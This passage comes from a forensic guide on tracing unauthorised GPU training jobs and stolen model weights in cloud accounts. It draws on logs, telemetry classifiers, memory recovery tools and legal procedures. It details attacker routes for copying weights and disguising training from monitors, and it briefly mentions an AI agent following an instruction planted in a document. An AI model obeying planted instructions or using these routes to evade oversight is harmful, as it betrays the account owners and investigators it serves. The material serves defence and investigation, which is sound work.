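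The same problem arises in SageMaker when several people share a role. According to AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity*, CloudTrail then shows the role but not the person. An administrator can configure SageMaker to pass each user's profile name as the source identity, and training jobs keep that name in the requests they make. This setting does not work in shared workspaces, where people edit the same notebooks and investigators would most need the name.

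The newer SageMaker Studio can pass on the individual user's identity, which lets administrators trace model training to a person (AWS News, *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation*, 2025). The company must first change the role's permissions (AWS, *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio*), so the feature will not help with a job that ran before the change.

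An AI agent working with an engineer's credentials produces the same records as the engineer. The most useful extra source is then the agent's history of prompts and tool calls, which can show where the instruction came from, even if an outsider planted it in a document. If a company gives each agent its own role, investigators can at least distinguish the agent's requests from the engineer's in CloudTrail.

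## How can investigators tell what ran on the GPUs?

Once investigators know who launched a GPU instance, they still have to find out what it did. The launch record and the bill look the same whether the GPUs trained a model, ran a chatbot, mined cryptocurrency or did nothing. An instance can sit idle because the intruder's script failed, and the training script from the November 28 intrusion probably would have failed.

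The table compares the traces that five uses of a GPU instance typically leave. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Inference means running a finished model to get answers.

| Trace | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning | Inference | Mining | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training library and script | The same, often with an adapter library | Model server | Mining program | Little or none |
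| Data read | Large dataset, throughout the run | Existing weights, then a small dataset | Weights, once at the start | Almost none | None |
| GPU memory | Nearly full, steady | Varies with the method | Often nearly full | Steady | Almost empty |
| GPU power | High, with a dip at each step | Similar | Follows the requests | High and flat | Low and flat |
| Traffic between GPUs | Heavy, at every step | Heavy if it uses several GPUs | Some, if the model spans GPUs | None | None |
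| Files written | Large checkpoints at intervals | Fewer or smaller checkpoints | Request logs | Few | None |
| Outside connections | Data source, experiment tracker | Model download, then little | Incoming requests | Long connection to a mining pool | Remote login, if any |

GPU memory use can help investigators distinguish training from inference, but there are exceptions. A common way of training takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per parameter to hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A model with seven billion parameters would therefore need about 112 gigabytes for training, compared with 14 to hold the weights for inference. But many model servers reserve nearly all of the GPU's memory when they start, so a GPU with full memory may only be running an idle server. Fine-tuning can also take much less than 16 bytes per parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method,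 saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter.

Utilisation is the GPU reading investigators are most likely to have, but it is easy to misread. NVIDIA's figure is the share of time the GPU was running anything, so a program that uses only a small part of the chip can still show 100%. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) reports that training and RowHammer, an attack that corrupts memory by accessing it repeatedly, both ran at 100% utilisation on one NVIDIA L40S, but training drew 349 watts and RowHammer drew 237. Investigators should therefore read utilisation and power together.

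The same paper treats moderate power draw at zero utilisation as a signature of mining, because its stand-in for a mining program drew 87 watts while the utilisation counter read 0%. Relying on this signature in a case would be risky, because the program was only a proxy and real miners have a strong incentive to run the GPU much harder than a quarter of the training load.

### What the disk holds

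If the network disk survived, it is usually the clearest evidence of what ran. Some of its files show only what someone prepared to run. A start-up script lists intended commands, and a container image contains the software a job would have used. The image may include PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, but people use PyTorch for inference as well as training. The container software's records are more useful because, unless someone has removed the container, they normally show the command it ran and when it started and stopped.

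A user's shell history shows what they typed, but not whether it worked. Bash, the usual Linux shell, normally saves the history only when a session ends, and records timestamps only if the user has turned them on. If the instance crashed or was shut down abruptly mid-session, the commands from that session may be missing.

Jupyter notebooks save each block of code with its output and number the blocks in the order they last ran. A notebook may therefore still show the progress of a training run. But copying the notebook to another computer also copies the output, so the run may have taken place elsewhere.

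Configuration files give the planned size of the model, the location of the data and the number of steps. They can also help distinguish fine-tuning from training from scratch. Hugging Face's software caches downloaded models in folders named after them, and a LoRA adapter usually comes with a small file that names the model it modifies. If that name is a path to one of the company's own models, the investigator may also have a weight theft to investigate.

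The best evidence that training took place often comes from an experiment tracker, a program that logs the loss (a measure of the model's error) during a run, with the step number and time. A loss that falls over thousands of steps is strong evidence that the run was updating a model's weights. TensorBoard, a common tracker, puts the start time and host name in each log file's name. On AWS, the default host name usually contains the private IP address, which investigators can match to the launch record.

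Weights & Biases, another tracker, also saves the command that started the run and the type of GPU. It normally sends this data to its own servers, so a copy may survive after the instance is gone. Investigators may find the account that received the data in the local folder, and can use it to work out where to send a preservation request.

A checkpoint that includes optimiser state came from training, since inference doesn't use it. The training may have happened on another machine, though, because some developers publish complete checkpoints for others to resume. File timestamps can usually show whether it did, because a training run writes checkpoints at fairly regular intervals, while a download puts them all on the disk within minutes of each other.

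### Timing a run

Many training programs put the step number in the name of each checkpoint. From the step numbers and timestamps of two checkpoints, an investigator can work out the speed of the run and estimate when it began.

| Time (UTC) | Evidence | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | Instance launches | |
| 03:10 | Checkpoint file | 2,000 |
| 04:00 | Checkpoint file | 4,000 |
| 04:50 | Checkpoint file | 6,000 |
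| 05:07 | Last loss entry in the tracker's log | 6,700 |
| 05:09 | Instance terminates | |

The program took 50 minutes for every 2,000 steps, or 1.5 seconds a step. At that rate, counting back from the first checkpoint places step zero at 02:20, 15 minutes after the launch, which is a plausible time for installing software and fetching data. Counting forward from the last checkpoint places step 6,700 between 05:07 and 05:08, which matches the log. The run therefore lasted about two hours and 47 minutes, and investigators need this figure to estimate the compute used.

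If the first checkpoint had instead been at step 20,000, the same speed would put step zero more than seven hours before the launch. In that case, the run must have resumed from a checkpoint made elsewhere, which may be the stolen model.

An intruder can change a file's times with one command, and copying a file may reset them. The upload time of a checkpoint saved to a bucket is much harder to falsify because the storage service sets it. A rate calculated from checkpoint times is also an average that includes pauses for testing the model and writing files. If the tracker's log has survived, investigators should use its more frequent entries and verify them against the checkpoints.

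### Recognising training from power and telemetry

If nobody saved the disk, telemetry may be the only record of what the GPUs did. Researchers have made good progress in recognising training from telemetry, though mostly to help regulators check whether an AI company is secretly training a model.

Earlier work studied jobs that nobody was trying to hide. The MIT Supercloud dataset contains monitoring logs from a university cluster, including the GPU use of individual jobs. In 2022, Tang and colleagues labelled part of it so that others could test methods of classifying workloads. Three studies from 2026 examined whether someone could disguise a training run.

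Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to distinguish training runs from all other runs. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs provide as standard, including power, temperature, memory use and utilisation. They recorded these once a second during 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, which included cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and idle GPUs. Almost half of the training runs were disguised.

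In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They recorded 17 language models in training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied the power use of a whole facility, but only in simulation.

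All three methods depend on the structure of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes some data. The backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, calculates how each weight should change, and the optimiser update then applies the changes. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because inference needs only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update was the easiest part to recognise, because memory speed limits it and the power dips briefly. When many GPUs train together, they also draw less power while they exchange results at every step. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, this makes the power rise and fall about once a second.

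| Study | Data | Main result | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 95.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises, 43–87% for the hardest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised five-second recordings on one GPU | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | As low as 27% in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

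Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% is their result for all runs together, but Gargiulo and Kulp misquote it as the average for disguised training. The disguises that were hardest to detect in Rahman and Tajdari's tests came from an opponent who had studied the classifier, which an ordinary intruder is unlikely to do.

Disguise also slows training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that it cut training speed by 28–69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the one disguise that defeated their detector needed 93–267% more computing to train a model equally well. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such overheads would make hiding a very large run uneconomic. They deter a thief less, because a thief isn't paying for the GPUs and loses only time.

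The larger problem for a forensic investigator is that the victim rarely has readings this detailed. At 1.5 seconds a step, a one-minute average covers 40 steps and hides their rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues' method requires at least two readings a second. A customer could set a monitoring agent to take one reading a second, as Rahman and Tajdari did, but CloudWatch discards such frequent readings within hours. One-minute readings can still show that the GPUs were heavily used all night, and perhaps that they paused every 50 minutes to write a checkpoint. If the pauses matched the recorded checkpoint times, the two records together would be better evidence than either alone.

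In the facility-meter simulation, the run to be detected accounts for 90% of the peak power of all the AI work behind the meter. A stolen job on eight GPUs in a data centre with thousands would account for a tiny fraction. The method might help if an intruder took over a whole cluster with its own meter, but it would be little use in an ordinary account break-in.

Investigators who compare suspect telemetry with known workloads should record the known workloads on several GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on telemetry from a single consumer graphics card, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%. Its accuracy was above 99% when they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth.

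A highly accurate classifier can still raise many false alarms. The same classifier flagged about 3% of the 30-second windows that were not training. If a provider scanned 1,000 windows of which ten were training, it would probably catch all ten but also flag about 30 others, so about three out of four alarms would be wrong. A positive result is more likely to be correct when an investigator already has strong grounds for suspicion, such as an unexplained instance and a training script.

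Some of those false alarms will come from legitimate work that looks like training. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the detector in their simulation responds to any regular cycle of the right speed. Scientific programs often alternate between heavy computation and waiting. *Minos* (2026), a study of power use on computing clusters, describes one called LSMS that sends only its matrix calculations to the GPU and leaves it almost idle in between. LSMS's bursts of GPU activity were too infrequent to look like the steps of a training run, but another program's might look more similar.

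Traffic between GPUs is promising evidence but hard to use. Rahman and Tajdari detected nearly all disguised training on several GPUs, and write that their classifier recognised the traffic that such training produces on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. But none of their nine readings measures NVLink, so the classifier can only have picked up side effects, such as changes in power. Flow logs also miss traffic between GPUs inside one server, because it never reaches the network. Only a job spread over several servers might appear in the logs, as large, steady flows between those servers.

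None of these methods identifies the model. The two studies that used real GPUs distinguish training from other work, but they don't distinguish fine-tuning from training from scratch, and neither tested its method on records from an actual intrusion. The readings may also be false. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that whoever controls the software that reads the GPU's counters can invent values or replay old ones. An intruder with administrator rights on the instance has that control. An outside probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it beforehand, which a cloud customer can't do.

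### Rebuilding a model from memory

If responders captured the machine's memory while the job was running, they may be able to recover the model itself. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) present a tool for this, AiP, in *AI Psychiatry*. They had in mind a self-driving car whose model keeps learning on the road and may have picked up a hidden flaw that an attacker planted, but the method applies equally well to an intruder's training job.

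AiP needs images of both system memory and GPU memory. The weights are usually on the GPU, but only as long rows of numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer of the model ends and the next begins. That information is in system memory, so AiP combines the two.

1. It finds the Python program in the image of system memory. Python keeps a list of its objects so that it can clear away those no longer in use, and AiP searches this list for the one that represents the model.
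2. From that object, it reads the name and shape of each layer.
3. It searches the program's memory for tensors (arrays of numbers) with matching names and shapes. It discards any that the program had already released or that point to invalid addresses.
4. It follows the address in each remaining tensor to the numbers in GPU memory.
5. It creates an empty model of the same design in a new program and fills it with the recovered weights.

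Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on 30 models, covering five designs in three versions each of PyTorch and TensorFlow, another popular library. AiP recovered every weight from all 30, and the rebuilt models had the same accuracy as the originals. Recovery took from about one minute to 11 minutes for the PyTorch models and almost six hours for the slowest TensorFlow model.

A recovered model does not by itself prove training, because a program that only runs a model has the same weights in memory. Two memory captures taken some time apart can prove it. In a further test, Oygenblik and colleagues trained two models continuously and captured memory every five minutes, ten times in all. Partway through, they began adding training images that taught the models a hidden flaw. In one of the recovered models, the flaw's success rate rose from almost zero to about 98% between one capture and the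 next, which showed that training had changed the weights in those five minutes. An investigator could compare the weights from two captures directly.

The tests were much smaller than the cases that matter most here. The largest model had 94.6 million parameters, about 1/740 as many as a 70-billion-parameter model. The test computer had one GPU, while a large model in training is often split across eight or more, each with part of every layer. Oygenblik and colleagues argue that AiP scales well because its running time did not grow in proportion to model size. This is encouraging, but the models they tested differed in size by a factor of only about 100.

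Capturing the GPU's memory may be the harder part. Oygenblik and colleagues used a feature of NVIDIA's debugging software that opens a channel when a program first contacts the GPU. Writing to the channel stops the program and saves the GPU's memory to a file. But the feature is off by default, and someone has to switch it on before the program starts. That was easy in a laboratory, but responders who discover an unauthorised job already running will probably find the feature off.

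The same group's next tool, ZEN, also recovers the code that defines a model. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, explain that if a developer has added custom layers, nobody else can run the model from its weights without the code for those layers. ZEN compares the recovered model with a library of known models, picks the closest, and identifies what the developer changed. It succeeded with all 21 models tested, the largest of which was the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

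ZEN could help investigators tell whether an intruder's model was derived from someone else's. Oygenblik and colleagues tested it by treating YOLOv10, a model that recognises objects in images, as a suspected copy of the older YOLOv8, though they knew it was a legitimate extension. ZEN gave the two an overall similarity score of 0.77, mostly because of their code, which scored 0.92. The design of their layers scored only 0.34.

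Such a match is not evidence of stolen weights, because ZEN compares designs and code and ignores the values of the weights. It might not distinguish a company's private version of Llama from the public one. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to compare the recovered weight values. The correct original was in ZEN's library in all 21 tests, so the perfect score doesn't measure how often ZEN would wrongly match a model unrelated to any in the library.

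For smaller jobs, investigators may be able to write an extension for Volatility, a widely used memory-analysis program, instead of using a research prototype. *Memory Forensics on ML Processes*, an online tutorial, shows how to write one that recovers PyTorch models. It uses PyTorch 2.0, a newer version than any in the AiP tests.

### Data left behind in GPU memory

Investigators could once realistically hope to recover data from a GPU after a program had exited, because freeing memory does not necessarily erase it. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, showed that an ordinary user could read what earlier programs had left in a GPU's memory. They reconstructed parts of web pages from Google Chrome and text from documents open in Adobe Reader. The method also worked on virtual machines, where a new tenant could read the previous tenant's data because the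 GPU had stayed powered on between them.

Leftover data in GPU memory was useful to investigators, but it was also a serious leak of customers' data, so cloud providers now have strong reasons to clear a GPU before giving it to the next customer. Such leaks have still been found recently. In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, which affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but found no sign of it on NVIDIA's. It exposed a small working area of the chip, enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers but far too small to hold a large model.

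NVIDIA still doesn't guarantee in its programming documentation that newly allocated GPU memory will be empty. Whether data from an earlier program remains there may depend on the driver, the GPU and how the provider has set it up. Responders who still control the machine could test this on an identical one, but they should plan as if the weights are lost once the program exits.

### What confidential computing hides

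Confidential computing protects a running program from the owner of the computer it runs on. The hardware creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the host's software cannot read. NVIDIA brought this to its data-centre GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), Hopper's implementation relies on memory encryption and isolated execution.

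This mainly affects investigations that depend on the provider. The provider could in principle copy an ordinary instance's memory from outside, without a login, but with a confidential instance it would get only encrypted data or be blocked. AiP and ZEN both need readable memory images. Oygenblik and colleagues note that AiP would still work on memory from a protected area if someone managed to collect it, but the protection prevents that.

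A customer who can log in to the instance as an administrator is in a better position, because the capture program would run inside the protected area. The worst case is an instance that only the intruder can log in to, because the provider can't inspect it from outside either.

Confidential computing provides one kind of evidence called attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about the state in which a protected environment started. Attestation can typically establish that the GPU was genuine, which firmware it had, and that the protection was on. It can also include a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. If a company allows only one approved image on its confidential instances, a different hash is good evidence that someone started other software.

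Attestation provides much less evidence of what happened later. If the approved image is a general-purpose Linux system, the hash will be the same whether the user then trained a model or mined cryptocurrency. The attestation statement is useful only if someone requested it at the time and kept it. Investigators must also trust the manufacturer, whose design is hard for outsiders to verify, as Wang and Oswald point out.

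The provider creates its other records outside the protected area, so investigators can still read launch records, bills, flow logs and any logs of file reads. The machine's power draw can also still be measured. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe should in principle still work, since it measures the current in a cable. Before asking the provider for a copy of the memory, investigators can normally use the instance type and settings in the launch record to tell whether it was protected.

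## How is a copy of the weights traced out of the cloud?

A thief can copy a model out of an account by several routes, each of which leaves different evidence. Some routes produce an event that gives the recipient's account number but no file names, while others produce a record of the file and its size that identifies the recipient only by a network address. The table shows what evidence investigators can expect on AWS.

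| Route | Main event | Logged by default? | Destination account? | File name? | Byte count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download from a bucket | GetObject | No | Only if the caller used their own account | Yes | Usually |
| Copy to another account's bucket | CopyObject | No | Bucket name, often with the owner's account | Yes | Not reliably |
| Automatic replication to another bucket | PutBucketReplication | Yes | Bucket name, sometimes with the account | No | No |
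| Sharing a snapshot or machine image | ModifySnapshotAttribute, ModifyImageAttribute | Yes | Yes, unless made public | No | No |
| Reading a snapshot directly | GetSnapshotBlock | No | Only if the caller used their own account | No | Estimate from the number of requests |
| Download through SageMaker's model registry | DescribeModel, then GetObject | Only DescribeModel | Only if the caller used their own account | Yes, from GetObject | Usually |
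| Upload from an instance to an outside site | None, only a flow log entry | No | No, only an address | No | Yes |

### Downloads and copies from storage

A GetObject event gives the requester's identity, the source address, the bucket and the file name. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* notes that CloudTrail includes byte counts for only some operations. Download events usually include a count, but upload events show zero bytes received. A search of CloudTrail for large uploads can therefore miss a whole model being moved into a bucket.

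S3's server access logs are better for measuring transfers. A sample record in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* lists the requester, the file name, the bytes sent and the file's full size. The last two numbers match, so the requester received the whole file. Download tools usually fetch large files in parts. AWS's command-line tool uses parts of about eight megabytes by default, so one five-gigabyte file produces about 600 records, and investigators have to add up the bytes sent across them.

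Access logs are less reliable than CloudTrail in other ways. According to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, they take up to a few hours to arrive and have no built-in check against tampering. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says that a record may arrive late, twice or never, and that the account's usage reports may include requests missing from the log. Investigators should therefore compare the two before concluding that nobody downloaded a file.

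Since February 2026, access logs have also included the AWS Region that each request came from (AWS, 2026), which helps investigators locate the downloader. If the company runs nothing in that Region, the downloader may have been using a machine in someone else's AWS account.

The person who downloaded a file may not be the person named in the CloudTrail record. A pre-signed link is a web address with a temporary signature, and anyone who has the link can use it. Creating the link leaves no record, because the signing happens on the creator's computer. When someone uses it, CloudTrail records a GetObject event under the signer's identity, with "QueryString" as the authentication method. An ordinary request, such as one in a sample from AWS, has "AuthHeader" instead.

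A thief can also have S3 copy a file directly into a bucket in another account. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains that both the account that made the request and the bucket's owner can receive a record of it. If the thief used the victim's credentials, the destination bucket can appear in the victim's log, but only if the victim's trail covers buckets in other accounts. Many companies log only the buckets that hold their own models.

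If the thief instead changed the bucket's policy to give an outside account access, the victim should find a PutBucketPolicy event, which AWS logs by default. The policy may contain the outside account's number. AWS also logs the setup of replication by default, and that record names the destination bucket. Replication normally copies only files added after setup, so a thief could use it to receive each new checkpoint of a model still in training.

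### The cross-account case in AWS's guide

In the AWS guide's case of copied and deleted files, 14 minutes passed with no apparent activity, which shows how hard it can be to find where the files went. The intruder came through an account that the victim trusted, using a role called CrossAccountS3Access. The session was named "dev-migration-script", which sounds like routine work, but AWS says the responders checked past deployments and found that nobody had authorised such a migration. The intruder later deleted three files six or seven seconds apart, probably with a script.

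AWS describes the two earlier copy operations as exfiltration, but its extracts don't name the bucket that received the files. S3 access logs normally record a copy as a read in the source bucket's log (REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET) and a write in the destination's (REST.COPY.OBJECT). AWS prints only the write. Taken literally, this means someone copied files into the bucket from which they were later deleted, as an extortionist might do to re-encrypt them with a new key. But AWS may have shortened the records for teaching. In a real case, the matching read and the CopyObject event would show which bucket the files came from and which received them.

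The third deleted file, a database backup, has no copy record, so the log doesn't show that the intruder took it. The session name is "threat-actor-session" in the CloudTrail extract but "dev-migration-script" in the access log. In real evidence these could be two sessions of the same role, and investigators would have to link them before attributing all the activity to one person. The account numbers in the CloudTrail record help trace how the intruder got in, but not where the data went.

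### Shared disks

Sharing a snapshot gives another account access to everything on the disk without sending any data through the victim's network. This is one of the easiest routes to trace, because the ModifySnapshotAttribute event contains the recipient's 12-digit account number. Elastic's detection rule *AWS EC2 EBS Snapshot Shared or Made Public* compares this number with the owner's. If the intruder made the snapshot public, the event contains "all" instead of an account number, and any AWS customer could have copied the snapshot.

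AWS allows only unencrypted snapshots to be shared publicly. To share an encrypted snapshot with another account, the intruder also has to share its encryption key, so investigators should look for a change to the key's permissions that names that account. The snapshot also has to be in the Region the recipient chooses, so the intruder may have to copy it there first, which produces another event.

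The sharing event doesn't show that anyone used the snapshot. To establish that, investigators need a SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated event or a SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated event, the one that was hard to interpret in the November 28 intrusion. Neither event lists files, so investigators have to open the company's own copy of the snapshot to see whether it held any weights.

An intruder can also read a snapshot block by block without sharing it or making a disk from it. AWS (2021) announced that CloudTrail could record these reads, but they are data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default. Each request returns at most 512 kibibytes, so reading a 140-gigabyte model would take about 267,000 requests. If data events were not logged, the bill may still contain evidence of the access. Vantage's *What is AWS EBS:directAPI.snapshot.List?* describes a separate charge for listing a snapshot's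 blocks. A company with no backup software that uses the EBS direct APIs should not see this charge.

Azure has a similar route, in which a user requests a temporary link to download a disk. By default, the Activity Log records the request but not who later used the link. On Google Cloud, the Admin Activity log records changes to who may use a snapshot or machine image.

### Theft through training platforms

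Managed training platforms keep finished models in a registry, which lists models and their versions and points to the files. Hawkins, who tests clients' defences for IBM, showed how to steal models from SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source program for tracking experiments and storing models. On SageMaker, the theft required only read access to the registry and S3.

Hawkins also published a query to detect this theft. It searches for one identity using one IP address to list the models, read a model's description, check the bucket's versioning and download a file, all within 24 hours. Default logging would record the first three events but not the download, which is a data event, so the query would find nothing in an account with default logging. The three logged events would be weak evidence by themselves, because data scientists routinely look up models. The query would also miss a thief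 who changed IP address between the lookup and the download.

MLflow's web server can log each request for a model file, but Hawkins says the administrator has to add logging options when starting it. In his scenario, the MLflow password was in plain text in a notebook, so the log might lead only to a login that several people could have used. For Azure's training service, he provides a query that looks for someone downloading a model and then replacing it. The query relies on storage logs, which are off by default. All of these attacks used valid credentials and ordinary platform features, and Hawkins reports no fixes from the platforms' makers.

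*ModeLeak* describes two flaws that Unit 42 found in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's training platform. To exploit the first, the researchers needed only permission to create a custom training job. The job ran under a Google-managed identity that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's project. To exploit the second, they deployed a poisoned model and, from inside it, copied every other deployed model in their test project. They also obtained the adapters of fine-tuned language models, even though Google's console did not let users export those models. Google fixed both flaws.

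The second attack would be hard for a customer to investigate alone because the files were in a tenant project, which Google owns and uses to run a customer's jobs. Unit 42 does not describe the logs. The customer's own logs would presumably show the deployment of the poisoned model but not the reads that followed, so Google would have to supply the records of those reads. The folder names contained identification numbers that Unit 42 matched to models in the customer's registry, and investigators could use the same numbers to work out which models an intruder had reached.

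Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that, by default, the identity of an AI agent deployed on Vertex AI could read every bucket in the project. If the customer had turned on Data Access logs, the reads should appear under that identity's email address, which looks like a normal part of Google's service. Google changed the deployment process and its documentation, and recommends that customers give each agent an identity with fewer permissions.

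Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes an attack that required no access to the victim's project. By default, Google's Vertex AI library uploaded models to a bucket whose name it built from the project's name and region, and it didn't check who owned the bucket. An attacker who created a bucket with that name first would receive the victim's model. Unit 42 mainly wanted to show that the attacker could then replace the model with a malicious one, but the upload had already given the attacker a copy of the weights. Google released fixes on 31 March and 15 April 2026.

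The flaw resembled an earlier one in Vertex AI Experiments, another part of the library, where bucket names were predictable. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* lists model theft among the possible effects of that earlier flaw. Google fixed it in version 1.133.0, but Unit 42 found the similar flaw in model uploads in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0.

The upload looks legitimate to investigators because the company's own engineer makes it and the bucket's name includes the company's project name. Google normally writes the audit log in the project that owns the bucket, which in this case is the attacker's. Investigators therefore need to check who owned each destination bucket at the time of the upload instead of trusting its name.

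### Joining the records of one upload

When a thief uploads weights from an instance to an outside site, no single record covers the whole transfer. In the invented case below, a program sends a 140-gigabyte checkpoint from an instance at the private address 10.0.3.17.

| Record | Entry | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Process log | 03:12:09, user "trainer" starts a file-transfer program | The program, the login and perhaps the intended destination |
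| Domain lookup | 03:12:09, 10.0.3.17 looks up files.example.net and gets 198.51.100.20 | The name behind the destination address |
| File-access log | 03:12:10, the program opens the checkpoint | Which files it read |
| Flow log | 03:12 to 03:22, 10.0.3.17 sends 145 GB to 198.51.100.20, port 443 | That a transfer of this size took place |
| Gateway counter | 148 GB leaves through the gateway in the same ten minutes | An independent check on the volume |
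| Bill | A matching charge for data sent to the internet | Confirmation that the data left the provider's network |

The flow log total is larger than the checkpoint because it includes packet headers. The destination address links the lookup to the connection, and the private address links both to the instance. Cloud providers reuse private addresses, so investigators also have to check that this instance held the address at the time.

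The evidence linking the program to the connection is weaker, because a flow log doesn't record which program sent the data. If two programs were uploading at once, the times might fit either. A memory image, or a list of open connections taken while the machine was running, can show which program held the connection.

Several of these records exist only if someone set them up beforehand. Linux does not normally log each file that a program opens, and AWS logs domain lookups only on request. Machines without public addresses often reach the internet through a NAT gateway, and AWS counts the traffic through each gateway automatically, so this record is more likely to exist. The count includes every machine behind the gateway, so it can support a flow log but can't replace it. The bill is even less detailed, but it may outlast the other records.

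Almost all uploads are encrypted in transit, which hides the file's name and contents and the account that receives it. Investigators can still see the address, port, timing and volume. They can often read the destination's domain name from the start of the connection too, but only if someone was capturing packets. If the thief used a relay or a virtual private network (VPN), the flow log shows that service's address instead of the final destination's.

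Investigators who can see the destination address may still not know whose account received the files, because large storage and model-hosting services use the same addresses for many customers. A connection to Hugging Face, for example, doesn't show whether the files went to the company's repository or a stranger's. The upload command, an access token on the disk or the hosting service's logs might identify the account.

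### Transfers that never reach the internet

Investigators who look only for internet traffic may miss a theft in which the weights stay inside the provider's network. When S3 copies a file between buckets, the data never passes through the victim's instance, so it doesn't appear in the victim's flow logs. Sharing a snapshot doesn't appear there either. The bill may not help, because many S3 transfers are free, according to AWS's *Understand Amazon S3 data transfer costs by classifying requests with Amazon Athena*. These free transfers include uploads from an instance to a bucket in the same Region, whoever owns the bucket.

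Such an upload can also bypass the NAT gateway and its counter if the network has a direct route to S3. A flow log would still record the connection, but it would show an S3 address, just as it does when the company saves its own checkpoints. Investigators could compare the volume sent with the total size of the checkpoints that arrived in the company's buckets. If the instance sent 300 gigabytes to S3 and those buckets received only 160, the other 140 went somewhere else.

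The hardest case on AWS is when a thief puts their own credentials on the victim's instance and uploads the weights to their own bucket. The thief's account is then both the requester and the bucket's owner, so the victim's CloudTrail data events don't record the upload. AWS can log requests that pass through a customer's private connection to S3, regardless of whose credentials signed them, but only if the customer turned this on beforehand. Otherwise, the best evidence is on the instance, in the command history or in a configuration file that names the bucket.

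### Finding out who received the weights

The most useful lead is an account number, because the provider can match it to a customer. A bucket name also works if investigators give the time of the upload, since someone else may take the name after the owner deletes the bucket. If responders find an AWS access key on the instance, any AWS customer can look up the account number from the key's ID. The lookup uses only the ID, which is not secret, and does not involve logging in with the key.

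Investigators should first report the account or bucket to the provider's abuse desk. The desk can suspend an account or remove a public file, but it will not normally tell the victim who the customer is. The victim should send a preservation request at the same time, covering the stored files, their earlier versions and the account's records. If the provider suspends the account before saving these, the suspension may warn the thief, who could still have copies elsewhere.

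Getting the customer's name usually takes a court order. In the United States, a company can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to let it subpoena the provider for the customer's details. The Stored Communications Act generally stops providers from handing over the bucket's contents in a civil case, but prosecutors can obtain them with a search warrant. In England, a company can seek a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires someone caught up in another person's wrongdoing to disclose information about it.

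If the provider is in another country, prosecutors may need mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence. This often takes months, so they should first ask for the data to be preserved. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, lets its members make urgent preservation requests to each other. Some newer arrangements are faster. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a provider that serves the EU to hand over evidence directly, normally within ten days. Companies can't use any of these procedures themselves, so they have to persuade the police or prosecutors to take up the case.

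Even a complete answer from the provider identifies only the account's registered owner, who may not be the thief. The thief may have registered with a false name and a stolen card, or taken over another victim's account. Other people may have had access to the bucket. Unit 42's test bucket, for instance, let anyone with a Google Cloud identity read and add files. Login addresses, payment records and device records can help connect the account to a person, but investigators need evidence of who controlled that account when the weights arrived.

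Responders who find the thief's password or access key should not use it to check the bucket for the weights, or even test whether it works. Owning the stolen files doesn't give the company permission to enter someone else's account, and doing so could be a crime under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the UK's Computer Misuse Act. It could also expose other victims' data, alert the thief, and add the responders' own activity to the logs that the police will later need. Deleting the weights would be worse, because it would destroy evidence and do nothing about copies stored elsewhere. Responders should record where they found the credentials, store them securely, and give the details to the police or the provider.

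## Which model files were taken, and how complete were they?

Investigators can often work out what a thief took without access to the thief's storage bucket. They compare the size of the transfer and the list of files that were read against the company's record of its model files. That record has to date from the time of the theft, because training programs keep writing new checkpoints and deleting old ones.

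### How large a model should be

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. Developers usually store finished weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. They can also quantise a model, storing each parameter in fewer bits with some loss of quality. The table gives the sizes for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Size |
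|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 35 GB |
| 8-bit weights | 1 | 70 GB |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Resumable checkpoint from mixed-precision training | 14 | 980 GB |

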